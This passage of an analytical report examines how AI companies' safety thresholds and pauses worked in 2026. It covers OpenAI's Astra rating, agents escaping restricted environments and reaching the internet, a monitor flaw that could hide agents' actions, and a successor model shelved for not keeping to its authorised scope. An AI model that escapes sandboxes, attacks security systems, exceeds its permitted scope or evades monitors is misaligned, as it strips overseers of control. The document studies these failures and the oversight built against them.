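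On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra. It paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

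OpenAI took the more cautious reading of "many" critical systems, though it could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not enough. The rating restricted what it could sell, and only a small group of testers got the full hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking.

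The promise to halt was less demanding in practice than it sounds. OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its view that the safeguards were sufficient in the same document, so by the time the rule clearly applied, the company had already decided it met the conditions for continuing. The rule allowed this, and the delays of the previous weeks were real, but OpenAI both set the standard for the safeguards and judged whether it had met it.

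Some of its evidence was encouraging. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This result is more reassuring the more tests were run. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 300 attempts among 10,000 agents given similar tasks.

### Pauses that no threshold required

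The most disruptive responses of 2026 had little to do with the written thresholds.

| When | What the company held back | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI stopped some model use in its research systems, then paused training of its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and later the possible Critical rating |
| August | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had entered real systems during tests |
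| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models and delayed its next training run by six weeks | No incident, according to its chief executive |

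OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible rating. The breach seems to have mattered more, since OpenAI began shutting down risky work in its research systems immediately afterwards, more than two weeks before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also ties the pause to the breach. Astra's rating probably explains more of the stricter security that followed. OpenAI didn't restart its largest training run until 28 August.

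The pause also produced a better tripwire than most of those in the companies' frameworks, because it has an indicator, a deadline and a fixed response. If OpenAI's monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applies to training and testing with tools, where the previous monitoring had gaps, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

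OpenAI has been slower to change the framework itself. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. On 29 October, OpenAI revised a different document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company admitted that its models don't yet fully match the new version. Such a description is useful for training, but it doesn't commit the company to do anything when a model behaves badly.

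The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it didn't say beforehand what test the safeguards had to pass. It had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it, which leaves open whether a more difficult route exists.

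Outsiders didn't learn that training had resumed until three weeks later, on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. So OpenAI stopped training because of an incident and restarted it on its own judgement.

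Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the best example of a developer acting on evidence about control. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model, partly because it kept within its authorised scope. The company held back the successor before release because it did not do so reliably. None of OpenAI's capability thresholds required this decision. The company could now turn the decision into a commitment by publishing the test and the failure rate that would block a release.

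Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of its next training run from November to January and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Dario Amodei called the training delay proactive, and Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. It had listed on the stock market on 19 November, which gave it a reason to keep launching products. Its fear of falling behind and outside pressure may both have contributed, but public information doesn't show how much each mattered.

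In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's own delay is some evidence against its reason for dropping the pledge to pause, because it stopped without waiting for its rivals and its shares rose on the news. But a six-week delay by one of the leading companies costs far less than an indefinite halt, and one day's share price can't show what the delay will cost.

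### What the thresholds changed

Across these cases, written thresholds mostly changed the conditions under which companies released a model, while incidents made them stop work. One reason is that the frameworks mainly list capabilities rather than events. None of OpenAI's thresholds covered an agent leaving its restricted environment, so the Hugging Face breach couldn't have crossed one. OpenAI failed to list the right event, but this doesn't show that it would have ignored such a threshold.

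There is less evidence that commitments protect people from ignoring slow change. The companies responded to sudden incidents within days without having promised to. The share of research that AI performs rose gradually, and Anthropic revised its threshold for this more often than any other. There was an argument for each revision, but because of them, no promised response took effect as AI went from leading under 1% of the company's research to leading 26%. A threshold of 10%, tied to a modest response such as an outside audit, would have been easier to define than "dramatic acceleration" and would already have been reached.

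Anthropic may be moving in this direction. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is preparing proposals on the speed of AI research, separate from the safeguards for particular models.

### The White House accord

Governments have so far done little that could stop a company from rewriting its own thresholds. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

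In November, Amodei called for rules that go further, with stronger risk assessments that include models used only inside AI companies, compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, and measures to stop AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. With compulsory testing, a developer could no longer decide alone whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the accord, a company could still loosen a threshold and have its auditor confirm a week later that it had followed its own rules.
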